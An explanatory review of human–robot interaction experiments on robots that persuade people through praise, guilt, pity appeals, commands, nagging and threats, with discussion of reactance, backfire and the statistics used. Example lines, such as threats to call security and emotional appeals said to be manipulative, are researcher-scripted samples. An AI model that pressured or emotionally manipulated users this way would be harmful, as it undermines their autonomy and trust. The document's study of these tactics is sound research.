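# Pressure, Guilt and Threat Tactics by Robots, and When They Backfire

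## What counts as pressure from a robot, and what counts as backfiring

Social robots interact with people through speech, gesture or expression. They clean stations, greet customers, coach patients and keep people company, and much of that work involves asking people to do things. A robot can ask politely and give a reason, but it can also flatter, plead, blame, repeat itself, give orders or threaten. For well over a decade, experimenters have compared these approaches to see whether people comply and what they think of the robot afterwards.

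A pressure tactic is an attempt to gain compliance by making refusal unpleasant, through threat, command, guilt, blame or repetition. Compliance here means doing what the robot requests, whether or not one's opinion has changed. In *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2021) asked people to imagine stowing luggage in a station locker while standing in the way of a cleaning robot. In one version the robot says "Please clear the way. Thanks a lot!" In another it says "Please clear the way for me, otherwise I have to call the security service!" Both requests begin with "please" and ask for the same thing, but the second is a pressure tactic because it threatens a consequence for refusing.

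### Where the tactics come from

Robot researchers took most of their tactics from research on how people get each other to comply. In 1967 the sociologists Gerald Marwell and David Schmitt published a list of sixteen "compliance-gaining" strategies, each summarized in a sentence. A promise is "If you comply, I will reward you." Altruism, in their sense, is "I need your compliance very badly, so do it for me." They then gave 608 undergraduates four imagined situations, each with sixteen messages, and asked which messages they would use.

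So the study recorded what people are willing to say to each other, but did not measure what works. Boster (1977), in *An Empathy Model of Compliance-Gaining Message Selection*, found other weaknesses. The categories overlap. For example, a father who tells his son that his friends would be proud of good marks is using "positive esteem", but the line fits "positive expertise" just as well, since both point to good consequences. Boster reanalysed the data and concluded that a single scale explained the choices, running from messages that please the listener to messages that hurt. Each persuader will go only so far toward the hurtful end. People went further when they thought the persuasion was for the other person's own good, which is relevant when designers give a robot a worthy cause such as health or saving energy.

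An older scheme, by the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven, lists five sources of a person's power over others: control over rewards, the ability to punish (coercive power), expertise, a recognised right to give orders (legitimate power), and being someone others want to resemble (referent power). A cleaning robot has little of any of these by itself. At a station it can borrow legitimate power from the company that runs the station and coercive power from the security guards. Babel and colleagues also ran a scenario in a kitchen, where the robot gives orders to its owner, and they expected people to react worse to the same words there for that reason.

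They justified applying the tactics to machines by the "media equation", the hypothesis that people respond socially to machines, much as they do to other people. The table lists the tactics that recur in the robot experiments. The lines for praise and guilt are illustrations; the others come from Babel and colleagues.

| Tactic | What it consists of | A robot's line | Nearest entry in Marwell and Schmitt's list |
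|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | A reason the person can assess | "Please clear the way, as I have to clean here." | Positive or negative expertise |
| Praise | Approval of the person, voiced to make agreement likelier | "You pack so carefully. Could you let me through?" | Liking |
| Appeal to pity | A request resting on the speaker's own distress or need | "I'm just a poor cleaner who has to do its job." | Altruism |
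| Guilt appeal | A message meant to make the person feel responsible for a harm or a failing | "Someone slipped here because people would not let me clean." | Moral appeal, negative self-feeling |
| Command | An order with no stated consequence | "Step aside!" | None |
| Threat | The announcement of a bad consequence if the person refuses | "If you do not leave the kitchen, I will go on strike." | Threat |
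| Insistence | Repeating or escalating a request after the person has hesitated or refused | "Get out of the way!", three times | Aversive stimulation |

When insistence works, it works because people give in to make the robot stop. Several experiments also use negative social feedback, in which the robot expresses disapproval of what the person has just done. Unlike in a guilt appeal, the robot need not mention any harm.

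The labels for these tactics are not fully settled. Roubroeks and colleagues (2010) tested what they called a threat, but Babel and colleagues point out that the message, which began "You have to set", states no consequence and is closer to a command. Grammar can also affect how people judge a request. "Thank you for leaving the kitchen" is worded politely, but participants rated it much like the rude requests, presumably because it takes their agreement for granted.

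Pressure also differs from manipulation, which influences people by exploiting emotion or weakness or by deceiving them, instead of by giving reasons they could assess. A robot that says "Step aside!" is pressuring people openly. An appeal to pity puts no penalty on refusal, but it can be manipulative if the robot has no distress to relieve.

### Reactance

The usual explanation for pressure that fails is reactance, the anger and resistance people feel when they think a freedom of choice is being taken from them. The social psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966. Rosenberg, Coulson, Falco and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tread on Me*, describe it as a sequence of four parts:

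1. A person believes that he or she has a certain freedom. This requires knowing about the option and feeling able to take it.
2. Something removes the freedom or threatens it. A ban removes it, while an attempt at influence merely threatens it. Even a favour can be a threat if it leaves the person feeling obliged to return it.
3. Reactance sets in, as anger mixed with negative thoughts, typically arguments against the message or its source.
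4. The person tries to get the freedom back, most directly by doing the very thing the message was meant to stop. Brehm's name for that was the boomerang effect. The person may also encourage others to do it, or turn hostile towards whoever made the threat.

At the lockers, the traveller assumes he may finish putting his bags away. The robot orders him aside. He is annoyed, because he thinks that he was there first and that a machine can drive round him. He then either stays where he is, or moves and thinks less of the robot.

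Evidence for the theory comes largely from messages between people, often about health. In one experiment that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, college students drank more after strongly worded warnings about alcohol than after mild ones. Reactance tends to be stronger when the threat is more severe, the intent to persuade is obvious, the wording is controlling ("must", "should") or the source has power or authority over the listener. Telling the listener they are free to refuse tends to weaken it.

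The theory alone does not settle whether a robot that keeps repeating an order will make people more defiant or more resigned. Two threats in quick succession can make a person more sensitive to the later one, which Rosenberg and colleagues discuss as a "reactive spiral". But someone who concludes that the freedom is gone for good may stop resisting.

People also differ in how easily they react this way. The questionnaire in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, an online trial with 4,013 participants, includes the statement "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me." Critics doubt how much such scales explain, and some suspect they mostly measure general feeling.

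Brehm thought researchers could not measure reactance directly and had to infer it from behaviour. Since 2005 researchers have measured it with questions about anger and counts of negative thoughts, but not all robot studies do this. Babel and colleagues describe participants who said they would not move as showing reactance, but they had no scale for anger. The theory predicts refusal, but people also refuse for many other reasons, such as having a train to catch.

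### Three kinds of backfire

A tactic backfires when it leaves the persuader worse off than a neutral request or silence would have. It can reduce compliance, worsen attitudes or lower trust, and researchers need to measure each one separately.

A tactic backfires on compliance when fewer people do as the robot asks, so whether it has backfired depends on the comparison. If 30% of people move for a robot that waits in silence, 60% for one that threatens and 80% for one that simply asks, the threat has doubled compliance relative to silence but cut it by a quarter relative to asking. Babel and colleagues used different baselines in different scenarios. At the station the robot stopped and waited without a word, while in the kitchen it announced that it would like to continue vacuuming, so "better than no strategy" is a lower standard at the station.

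A backfire in attitude means that people's opinions move away from the position the robot argues for. After a robot lectures them about wasted electricity, a person might turn the heating down but care less about saving energy. To detect this, researchers have to ask people's opinions before and after the lecture, or compare them with people who heard no lecture. This kind of backfire rarely applies to a cleaning robot, which only needs people to move out of its way and doesn't argue for a position.

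A backfire in trust is easy to miss because people do what the robot asks but come away trusting it less, or not wanting it around. In the station scenario, how acceptable participants found the robot's behaviour did not correlate with whether they said they would move, so counting who moved would not have revealed their dislike. The loss of trust matters more if the robot will need the same person's cooperation again, which is likely at home and unlikely on a station concourse.

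### How the experiments work

In a laboratory session, a participant meets a real robot. Often a hidden operator watches from another room and triggers the robot's lines, while the participant believes the robot is acting on its own. This "Wizard of Oz" set-up avoids speech recognition failures and gives every participant the same words. But because a person decides when the robot speaks, it can seem better at reading people than any robot on sale, and an operator who knows which result the researchers hope for may time the lines accordingly. The main advantage of laboratory sessions is that researchers can observe behaviour, such as whether the participant moved, how long it took and which option he or she chose.

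Video studies and imagined scenarios are cheaper and reach more people. Participants watch a clip or read a description, then report what they would do, so these studies measure stated compliance. Babel and colleagues combined the two methods. Their participants watched clips of 5 to 12 seconds in which a robot drove towards the camera, looked at a drawing of the scene, and read the robot's words, such as a threat to call security, as text. They then chose between moving immediately, moving, moving after finishing their own task, and not moving. The researchers counted only the first two answers as compliance, so someone who would have moved half a minute later counted as not complying.

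Stated and observed compliance can differ in either direction. People answering a questionnaire may say they would defy a robot because no robot is waiting and no passers-by are watching. They may also say they would politely comply when they wouldn't if they were rushing to catch a train. A questionnaire alone can't show which error is larger, and the error may differ between tactics. A threat probably loses more of its force on paper than a polite request does, since much of that force comes from the robot's presence.

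Results also depend on who takes part and the order in which they see the tactics. The station study had 61 participants, 89% of them students, with an average age of 24. Each saw five of the fifteen tactics, so about twenty people judged each tactic, and one person's answer could shift its compliance rate by five percentage points. A threat may also have looked worse to participants who had just seen a thank-you.

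### Reading the numbers

Two statistics appear throughout this research, the p-value and the effect size. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tactic made no difference. Researchers conventionally call a result "significant" when p is below .05. The p-value is not the probability that the result is a fluke. The effect size, not the p-value, measures how large the difference is.

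Babel and colleagues' station study shows why both are necessary. They sorted the requests into negative, neutral and positive and compared the answers. For compliance the groups differed with p < .05, and for trust with p < .001, so both results are significant. The effect size they report, partial eta squared, is the share of the variation in answers that goes with the kind of request, after the analysis has set aside other variation it can account for, such as some people giving higher ratings throughout. It follows from the test statistic F and its two degrees of freedom, which reflect the number of groups and the amount of data:

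partial eta squared = (F × df₁) / (F × df₁ + df₂)

The kind of request accounted for 8% of the variation in what people said they would do and 61% of the variation in how much they trusted the robot. These shares are calculated from the F statistics. For compliance, F(2, 114) = 4.7, which gives 9.4 / (9.4 + 114) = .08. For trust, F(2, 120) = 93.7, which gives 187.4 / (187.4 + 120) = .61.

Other studies report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. At 0.8, the average person in the higher group scores above about 79% of the lower group. When the outcome is yes or no, researchers often report an odds ratio. If 50% comply with one request and 80% with another, the odds are 1 to 1 and 4 to 1, and the odds ratio is 4.

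A finding of "no significant difference" in a small study is weak evidence that two tactics work equally well. If ten of twenty people comply with a threat and fifteen of another twenty comply with a polite request, the difference is large but still misses the .05 threshold. By contrast, making many comparisons can produce false positives. A researcher who makes twenty independent comparisons where no real differences exist has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result, and an experiment with fifteen tactics and six ratings of each allows far more than twenty comparisons.

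## Ten tactics in a guessing game, then rewards against penalties

In *It Would Make Me Happy if You Used My Guess* (2019), Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat of the University of Toronto asked 200 people to estimate how many jelly beans were in a jar. Two small humanoid NAO robots, named Luke and Leia, suggested different numbers and competed to influence each person's guess, using tactics picked at random from a set of ten.

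A guessing game suits this kind of comparison. Most people can't count the beans in a jar by eye, so a suggestion is useful to them, and because the answer is a number, researchers can measure how close each person's guess came to the robot's suggestion. But people lose almost nothing whether they follow the robot or defy it, and a threat probably needs higher stakes to frighten anyone.

### The ten tactics

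Saunderson and Nejat also drew on the compliance-gaining research. *A Systematic Review of Experimental Work on Persuasive Social Robots* (Liu, Tetteroo and Markopoulos, 2022), which covers 54 papers, lists all ten tactics by name. The first four lines in the table come from an account by the University of Toronto's engineering faculty, and matching the polite request to "direct" is an inference from its wording. The last six lines illustrate what the names suggest and are not the robots' words.

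| Tactic | A robot's line | Why the listener should use the number |
|---|---|---|
| Affect | "It would make me happy if you used my guess." | It pleases the robot |
| Logical | "My computer vision system can detect … jelly beans." | The robot has counted |
| Criticise | "You would be an idiot if you didn't take my guess." | Refusing is stupid |
| Direct | "Please, will you use my guess …? Thank you." | The robot asked |
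| Authority | Illustration: "I'm the expert here, so use my guess." | The robot knows best |
| Cooperative | Illustration: "Let's solve this together with my guess." | The two are a team |
| Deceit | Illustration: "The organisers told me the answer." | A false claim to know |
| Exclusive | Illustration: "I'm giving this number only to you." | The listener is privileged |
| Liking | Illustration: "You seem nice, so take my number." | The robot is friendly |
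| Threat | Illustration: "Use my guess, or I'll tell everyone how badly you did." | Refusing has a price |

Few of these lines are about the number of beans in the jar. The logical line is, but the listener can't check it, and a second robot is proposing a different number. The emotional line gives no information about the jar, so a person who moves towards that robot's number is more likely to be doing it a favour than to have changed their mind about the beans.

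The robots also gestured as they spoke. The emotional robot clutched its hands to its chest, and the logical one repeatedly pointed at the jar as if counting. Any difference between the two could come from the gestures as easily as from the words.

Each tactic was also only one version of a general idea, and Liu and colleagues warn that results can depend on how an idea is carried out. They describe three experiments on whether a group of robots can pressure a person into a wrong answer. The first found no effect, but the second, in which the robots answered in unison, and the third, which mixed robots with human actors, both found one. So the threat's poor result in the jelly bean game may not hold for a different threat or a different robot.

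### Putting a number on influence

Liu and colleagues report the outcome of the game in three ways: the share of people who wrote down exactly the robot's number, the share whose estimate fell within 10% of it, and the share who said they had used the robot's information. The first two compare the final estimate with the suggestion. If researchers also have a guess from before the robot spoke, they can work out how far the person moved:

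influence = (final guess − first guess) / (suggested number − first guess)

Researchers who study advice-taking call this the weight of advice. It is 0 when the person ignores the suggestion, 1 when they adopt it fully, and negative when they move away from it.

In an example with invented numbers, a woman first guesses that the jar holds 400 beans. Luke suggests 600, Leia suggests 300, and she settles on 500. Her score for Luke is (500 − 400) / (600 − 400) = 0.5. Her score for Leia is (500 − 400) / (300 − 400) = −1, because she moved 100 beans away from Leia's suggestion, which was 100 below her first guess.

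Under the closeness measure, the same woman counts as following Luke only if she answers between 540 and 660. She answered 500, so she counts as uninfluenced, although Luke moved her halfway. A man who planned to write 580 before either robot spoke, and then did, counts as following Luke although he did not change his answer.

### Emotion and logic in front, but not reliably

The emotional tactic came first on all three measures. Of the people who heard it, 51% said they had used the robot's information, 16% wrote down the robot's exact number and 27% came within 10% of it. The logical tactic came second, with 13% writing down the exact number and 19% coming within 10%. Saunderson had expected the logical tactic to work best. He told U of T Engineering that people responded to the emotional robot with "oohs" and "awws" and remarks about how cute it was.

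Half the people who heard the emotional line said they had used the robot's information, but only about a quarter ended up near its number. Some may have moved part of the way toward it, like the woman in the example. Others may have overstated the robot's influence to please the researchers or because they felt fond of the robot. This gap is a reason to be careful with self-reported compliance, even when people are describing what they did a minute earlier.

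None of the differences between the tactics was statistically reliable. Liu and colleagues report that no tactic was more persuasive than another. Babel and colleagues, who borrowed from the study in designing their cleaning robots, also report that the tactics did not differ in persuasiveness or trustworthiness, though participants rated the threat worst. Saunderson and Nejat called the study exploratory and claimed only that the emotional and logical tactics had more potential and deserved further research. If each robot drew its own tactic, about forty people heard each one, and the gap between 16% and 13% is roughly one person.

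The threat and the insult therefore did not rank first, but neither demonstrably backfired. Participants did not trust the robot measurably less when it called them an idiot than when it said please. An insult about a jar of sweets from a knee-high robot may have sounded like a joke, or the study may have been too small to detect a loss of trust. The threat's poor rating fits reactance theory, but the robot did not reliably lose influence by using it.

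Another reason not to rely on the ranking is that when researchers compare ten small groups, the group that comes first has usually had some luck and tends to do less well the next time. The obvious remedy is to test the top tactics again with new people.

### A retest against a neutral robot

In *Investigating Strategies for Robot Persuasion in Social Human–Robot Interaction*, Saunderson and Nejat (2022) kept the jelly-bean guessing game and the two robots, but one robot now used either the emotional or the logical tactic while the other behaved neutrally. The emotional robot had significantly more influence than both the logical robot and the neutral one.

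This is much better evidence than the first study. The researchers tested only two tactics, both chosen in advance. The neutral robot also provides a baseline that the ranking of ten tactics lacks, since it shows how many people end up near a robot's number when the robot makes no special effort. One weakness is that both robots were trying to influence the same guess, so a person who moved towards one usually moved away from the other. Part of the emotional robot's lead may therefore come from drawing people away from the neutral robot.

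The robots' influence did not differ significantly between men and women or between age groups. People in business, engineering and the physical sciences followed the robots more closely than people in the life sciences and humanities. Field of study was the only one of the three comparisons to show a difference, though, so it could be chance.

The robot's line "It would make me happy" may be manipulative, even though it isn't a threat or an order and refusing carries no penalty beyond the thought of a disappointed robot. It is a mild relative of the appeal to pity, since the request rests on what the robot supposedly feels. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) sorts the ways robots pass for human into levels, using the jelly bean game as a case. The logical line belongs at the lowest level because it mostly reminds people that they are dealing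 with a machine. The emotional line approaches the third because it implies that the robot can be made happy.

Participants do not seem to have believed it, however. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, they recognised that the robot had no such feelings and were still more likely to help it. Saunderson attributes this to people's need for social connection. If he is right, the line works without making people believe something false, and telling them that robots have no emotions would do little to protect them. It would still be manipulative in so far as it plays on emotion and offers no reason to think the number is correct. Emotional appeals can also reduce people's trust in a robot in other settings, an effect the game did not show.

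### Pepper as helper and Pepper in charge

In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (2021), Saunderson and Nejat then turned from wording to roles, distinguishing two kinds of authority. Formal authority comes with a position, such as boss, teacher or parent. Real authority is control over things people care about, which in this study was money. The researchers expected a robot with formal authority to be more persuasive than one without, because studies of people usually find this.

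They recruited 32 people aged 18 to 41 and randomly assigned half to each condition. The robot was Pepper, a humanoid about four feet tall. In the authority condition, Pepper ran the experiment with no one else in the room, calling the participant in, offering a seat and giving the instructions. Saunderson watched through a camera and saw most people look uncomfortable for the first thirty seconds to two minutes. In the peer condition, Saunderson ran the session himself and introduced Pepper as a helper.

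The tasks tested attention and memory. Hopkin's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick* describes one in which the participant hears a string of directions, such as up, down, left and right, and then names the resulting position on a grid. The participant answered, Pepper made a suggestion, and the participant gave a final answer. The first answer let the researchers measure how far participants moved toward Pepper's suggestion, as well as how close they ended up to it. According to Cosmos' *Beware the robot bearing gifts*, Pepper's suggestion was always correct, and each participant started with $10 that could grow or shrink.

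According to the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures*, each participant did three tasks twice. The first time, Pepper offered money for correct answers. The second time, it took money away for wrong ones. Each participant therefore experienced both rewards and penalties, but saw Pepper in only one of its two roles. Cosmos instead describes a friendly Pepper that paid people and an authoritative Pepper that fined them. That design conflicts with the university's account and would make it impossible to separate the effect of the role from the effect of the money.

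Pepper was more persuasive as a peer than as an authority, and more persuasive with rewards than with penalties. Popular Science reports that as a peer, Pepper was about 60% persuasive with both men and women, but as an authority it was only around 25% persuasive with men and 45% with women. These figures are probably average amounts of influence rather than shares of people, because the same article reports that most people in the authority condition had changed answers to match Pepper's hints by the end.

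People complied less with Pepper in the authority role than in the helpful peer role. The authority role doesn't seem to have backfired compared with having no robot at all, since people still moved towards Pepper's answers. The gap between men and women is less certain, because sixteen people met the robot in charge and the comparison may include only about eight of each.

Saunderson called that gap the most surprising part of the study, because he had not usually seen men and women respond differently to persuasive robots. He later found a review of 70 studies in which men tended to be more defiant towards authority figures. He suggested that the men felt threatened, but called this explanation "a bit speculative". He proposed it after seeing the result, so the result can't be used to test it.

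The experiment also involved less pressure than its headline suggests. In Hopkin's recording, the robot in charge offers its own count of police stations and then politely asks, "what is the final guess you would like to lock in?" It does not order anyone to accept its answer. The penalties were not threats either. Pepper deducted money for wrong answers, not for refusing its advice, so someone who rejected its suggestion and answered correctly would have lost nothing. The study is good evidence about who a robot should appear to be, but weak evidence about how people respond when a robot orders them to obey and threatens them if they don't.

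### When following the robot means choosing worse

In the Toronto experiments, people lost nothing by taking the robot's advice. Nobody knew how many beans there were, and Pepper's suggestions earned people money. A shop or a bank may want its robot to persuade customers to choose something that is worse for them, which is harder.

Mojgan Hashemian and colleagues in Lisbon tested rewards and punishments as ways for a robot to persuade people. *Persuasive Social Robots using Reward/Coercion Strategies* (2020) gives early results from 90 participants who had to make a real choice while a robot tried to steer them to the less desirable option. *Investigating Reward/Punishment Strategies in the Persuasiveness of Social Robots* (Hashemian, Couto and colleagues, 2020) describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. The robot rewarded people in one condition and punished them in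 another, and the researchers compared both with a control condition. The robot succeeded in getting people to pick the less desirable option. The reward and punishment groups did not differ in how warm they found the robot or how uncomfortable it made them.

This study tests coercion more directly than the Pepper study because the robot used rewards and punishments to steer the choice itself. The results don't support the idea that people like a robot less when it punishes them than when it rewards them, but the sample of about thirty people in each condition was too small to refute it.

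As in the station study, people's ratings of a robot need not match how much they comply with it. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which a Pepper robot that showed goodwill got people to exercise more, but their ratings of its credibility and likability were unrelated to how much they exercised. In interviews afterwards, some participants doubted its sincerity.

An earlier experiment by the same Lisbon group found the opposite difference between the two. In *Social Power in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hashemian, Paiva and colleagues, 2019), 51 people chose between three identical boxes of coffee capsules without knowing what was in them. Two robots with the same face but different names and voices each promoted one box, and no robot promoted the third, which stood between them. One robot gave facts about its coffee. The other told jokes, which the researchers treated as a social reward.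 Without persuasion, each box should attract about a third of the choices.

The joker and the expert were similarly persuasive, although people rated them differently on warmth and competence. Hashemian and colleagues point out that jokes, unlike money, never run out. But a joke told to win someone over is only loosely a reward, because the person has already enjoyed it whichever box they choose. It is closer to the "liking" tactic in the jelly bean game than to Pepper's payments.

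### Do the explanations for Pepper's results hold up?

Saunderson and Nejat explain the advantage of rewards over penalties with prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. People also tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and take risks when they stand to lose. Because participants followed Pepper more when they stood to gain, Saunderson and Nejat infer that participants saw its suggestion as the safer option and their own answer as the gamble.

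Working through the payments casts doubt on this inference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks their own answer has a 50% chance of being right and Pepper's has a 70% chance. In the reward round, where a right answer earns a dollar, Pepper's answer gives them a 70% chance of the dollar and their own gives them 50%. In the penalty round, where a wrong answer costs a dollar, Pepper's answer gives them a 30% chance of losing a dollar and their own gives them 50%. Pepper's answer is the better bet in both rounds, however much the person hates losing or enjoys risk, because the two answers have the same possible outcomes and differ only in the odds. If anything, people who hate losses should want good advice more in the penalty round.

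Prospect theory could still be part of the explanation if the payment depended on how close an answer came to the truth. It could also apply if people had only a vague sense of how reliable Pepper was, since people treat vague odds differently for gains and losses. Either explanation would need evidence about how risky participants thought each answer was.

The order of the rounds could be a simpler explanation. According to the university, rewards came first and penalties second. By the second round participants had practised the tasks, so they may have been more confident in their own answers and needed the robot's less. They could also have relied on Pepper more, if they had noticed by then that it kept being right. Running the penalty round first for half the participants would separate the effect of order from the effect of using rewards or penalties.

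People may also just dislike a robot that takes their money. Saunderson told Hopkin that participants seemed very uncomfortable with a robot that was in charge and used its authority "in a slightly negative way". If people generally reacted this way, the Lisbon robot should have been rated more uncomfortable to deal with when it used punishment than when it used reward, but the ratings showed no such difference.

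Penalties do not always work worse than rewards, either. In *Carrot or stick* (2020), 60 students learned a language with a robot that rewarded them, punished them or gave no feedback. The punished students learned most, followed by the rewarded ones, and the type of feedback made no difference to their motivation. That study measured learning rather than agreement with the robot. A penalty after a mistake shows a student which answer to fix, which may be useful even from an unpleasant teacher. In the Pepper study, the penalty did not help people choose between two answers.

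Saunderson's main explanation for the poor performance of the robot in charge is its doubtful legitimacy. He argues that people follow an authority when they feel they share an identity and goals with it and trust it to reach those goals. The participants had just met Pepper, which he calls "a bag of wires and bolts". This is plausible, but it explains only part of the result. If people simply rejected Pepper's claim to authority, the robot should have done about as well as it would have without the claim, but it did considerably worse.

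The peer robot may have done better partly because a human researcher ran its sessions and told participants that the robot was there to help. That amounts to a recommendation from a legitimate authority, much as a cleaning robot at a station gets authority from the company that runs it. The comparison changed both Pepper's role and whether a person vouched for it, so some of the peer robot's advantage may be due to Saunderson's presence and endorsement. His own hopes probably didn't produce the advantage, since he had expected the opposite result.

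The remaining explanation is threatened autonomy, or reactance. The stronger drop among men fits it, as does their resistance to advice that would have earned them money. The robot's wording fits it less well, because asking people which guess they would like to lock in leaves the choice with them, and such reminders usually weaken reactance. The words Cosmos quotes from participants, "inhuman" and "creepy", also sound more like unease than anger, and people alone with a talking robot for the first time may be uneasy whatever it asks of them. Sessions run by a person in charge, with no robot present, would show how much of the resistance comes from being told what to do and how much from the robot itself.

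## Cleaning robots that explain, nag, command and threaten

In the Toronto guessing games, people lost nothing by taking the robot's advice. A cleaning robot that asks someone to move is asking for more, because moving takes the person's time and mainly helps the robot do its work. Babel and colleagues ran two online studies of such disputes, one set at the station lockers and one in a kitchen. Participants also judged the same words from robots and from humans, a comparison the Pepper study lacked.

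### Two disputes over floor space

The kitchen study had 93 participants with an average age of 38. A professional recruiter found about half of them. Participants imagined that guests were due for a party in 15 minutes and that they still had something to prepare. The robot had to vacuum before the guests came, so either the person or the robot had to give way. As at the station, each participant saw five of fifteen tactics, chosen at random: two the researchers expected people to dislike, two they expected people to like, and one neutral.

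A few of the fifteen tactics were physical. In one, the robot lurched forward, stopped, and moved forward again until it touched the luggage. The table lists the main spoken tactics and the rating participants most often gave each, on a five-point scale from very bad to very positive.

| Tactic | At the station | In the kitchen | Rating (station / kitchen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Stops and waits in silence | "I would like to continue to vacuum the kitchen!" | Positive / neutral |
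| Explanation | "Please clear the way, as I have to clean here." | "If I can not vacuum here now, you do not have a clean kitchen …" | Neutral / neutral |
| Appeal | "Would you please clear the way for me?" | "Would you be so kind and would leave the kitchen for that?" | Positive / positive |
| Thanks | "Please clear the way. Thanks a lot!" | "I would be very grateful if you could leave the kitchen." | Positive / positive |
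| Repetition | "Get out of the way!", three times | The baseline sentence, three times | Bad / very bad |
| Command | "Step aside!" | "Leave the kitchen!" | Bad / bad |
| Threat | "Please clear the way for me, otherwise I have to call the security service!" | "If you do not leave the kitchen, I will go on strike." | Very bad / bad |
| Appeal to pity | "I'm just a poor cleaner who has to do its job." | "I'm just a poor robot who has to vacuum here." | Bad / positive |

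### Pressure was disliked and did not pay

Babel and colleagues based their predictions on negotiation research. Some negotiators try to win as much as they can for themselves, using threats or emotional appeals, while others explain what they need and look for a trade. Babel and colleagues expected threats and emotional appeals to get more people to move but reduce goodwill toward the robot. They also thought people would resent these tactics more from a robot than from a person, because most people see robots as servants, without the standing to give orders.

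As predicted, people in both settings found the negative tactics less acceptable than the neutral and positive ones, and they trusted the robot less and feared it more when it used them. In the kitchen, acceptance was 1.63 points lower for negative than for positive tactics on a seven-point scale. People also said they would comply less often with the negative tactics than with the positive ones.

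The next table shows how much of the variation in each answer went with the kind of request, measured by partial eta squared.

| Outcome | Station | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Stated compliance | .08 | .23 |
| Acceptance | .68 | .33 |
| Trust | .61 | .27 |
| Fear | .59 | .28 |

At the station, the robot's manner strongly affected what people thought of it but only modestly affected whether they said they would move. In the kitchen, it affected opinions less and compliance more. A plausible reason is that people in a station are used to stepping aside for cleaning staff they don't much like, while at home they feel free to act on their annoyance.

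The acceptance and trust figures are probably too high, however, because the researchers grouped the tactics for this analysis by participants' own ratings. The "negative" group therefore consists of lines that people had called bad, and people seldom accept a line they have called bad. The compliance effect is smaller but less exposed to this problem, because people can call a line bad without saying they would stay put.

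Babel and colleagues tried two tactics that used bystanders, both only at the station. In one, the participant learned that the robot would thank anyone who moved, loudly enough for people nearby to notice. In the other, the robot said "Get out of the way, I have to clean here!" and grew louder, so that more and more people looked round. With the public thanks, 86% said they would move, compared with 41% with the public scolding. Another 11% said they would not move at all when scolded. Average acceptance was 5.1 out of 7 for the thanks and 2.6 for the scolding.

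About twenty people judged the public thanks and about twenty the public scolding. If these were separate groups, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 70 percentage points, so its direction is much more certain than its size. The audience probably had little to do with the gap. An ordinary apology or thank-you that didn't mention bystanders did about as well as the public thanks, and the public scolding did about as well as the other unpleasant tactics, so tone alone could explain both results.

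Compliance in the kitchen was much lower throughout. The thank-you that assumes agreement ("Thank you for leaving the kitchen") got 26%, which the researchers describe as typical of the negative tactics there. A two-step request, first to step aside and then to leave the room, got 46%, about average for the positive tactics. Most people who didn't leave their kitchens preferred to finish what they were doing first.

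### What failed to beat the baseline

The researchers had also predicted that any tactic would work better than none, and most did. The exception at the station was the command "Step aside!", which persuaded no more people than waiting in silence did. The exception in the kitchen was the threat to strike, which worked no better than just announcing that the robot would like to continue.

Babel and colleagues are inconsistent about which tactics failed. In their summary of the station study, they also call the pity line and a joke promising good weather tomorrow ineffective, although both had beaten silence in their detailed results. They add the command to the kitchen failures in the same way. They report no significance tests for these comparisons, so a few more participants could easily reverse the borderline results. The command and the threat are most likely to be real failures, since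 about a third of participants in the kitchen study said they would not comply with them.

Travellers were more likely to say they would move when the robot threatened to call security than when it waited silently, but less likely than when it asked nicely. In both studies, participants found no tactic more acceptable than silent waiting.

The nagging robot in the kitchen said the baseline robot's sentence three times, so repetition was the only difference between them. Nagging raised stated compliance but lowered the usual rating from neutral to very bad, and people put the nagging robot among the rudest and most frightening. A designer who measured only stated compliance would conclude that nagging works.

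The other useful comparison is between the explanation and the threat. The explaining robot tells its owner that without vacuuming, the kitchen won't be clean for the party. The threatening robot says it will go on strike, which would have the same result that evening. The explanation beat the baseline and the threat did not. Since the consequences were roughly equal, people seem to have minded that the robot itself would be the cause. But a strike could last longer than one evening, and people may also have found the threat silly or taken it as a sign that the robot was faulty. Nine participants wrote that they would respond to an unpleasant request by switching the robot off.

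### The "poor cleaner"

The researchers had expected people to like the appeal to pity, but people at the station usually rated it bad. They also found it one of the two least trustworthy of the tactics expected to be pleasant, and reported more fear of the robot after it than after the other neutral or pleasant requests. In the kitchen, the most common rating was positive.

Babel and colleagues attribute this to the robot's role. They suggest that people in a station treat a cleaning robot much as they would treat cleaning staff, and that a cleaner who tells a stranger about his hardships is being too personal. At home the robot is already subordinate, so pleading fits its role.

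That may be right, but the wording changed too. The kitchen robot first asked "Would you please leave the kitchen for me?" and then called itself a poor robot. The station robot first complained of its misery and then told people to clear the way. It also called itself a "cleaner", a human job, and people may have disliked the pretence. An experiment using the same sentences in both places could separate these explanations.

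The kitchen result is also weaker support for appeals to pity than it looks. When the researchers compared speakers, people accepted the plea only from the household member. Participants may have thought the plea was nice enough but not wanted to hear it from a vacuum cleaner.

### The same words from a person

At the station, participants rated each tactic as used by four speakers: Pepper, the small Roomba vacuum, the CR700 industrial cleaning machine, and a human cleaner in overalls pushing the same machine. They accepted the threat to call security more readily from the human than from any robot, and the speaker accounted for 31% of the variation in their ratings.

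The human cleaner did better than the robots not only with the threat but also with the appeal (28%), the appeal to pity (23%), the statement of benefit (19%) and the apology (15%). The threat benefited most from a human speaker, but only by a small margin, which is weak evidence that people are especially willing to accept threats from humans. With the other spoken tactics, such as the explanation, the command and the repeated order, people accepted the human's words no more readily than the robots'. The human's clip always came after those of the three robots, so some of the advantage might be relief at seeing a person.

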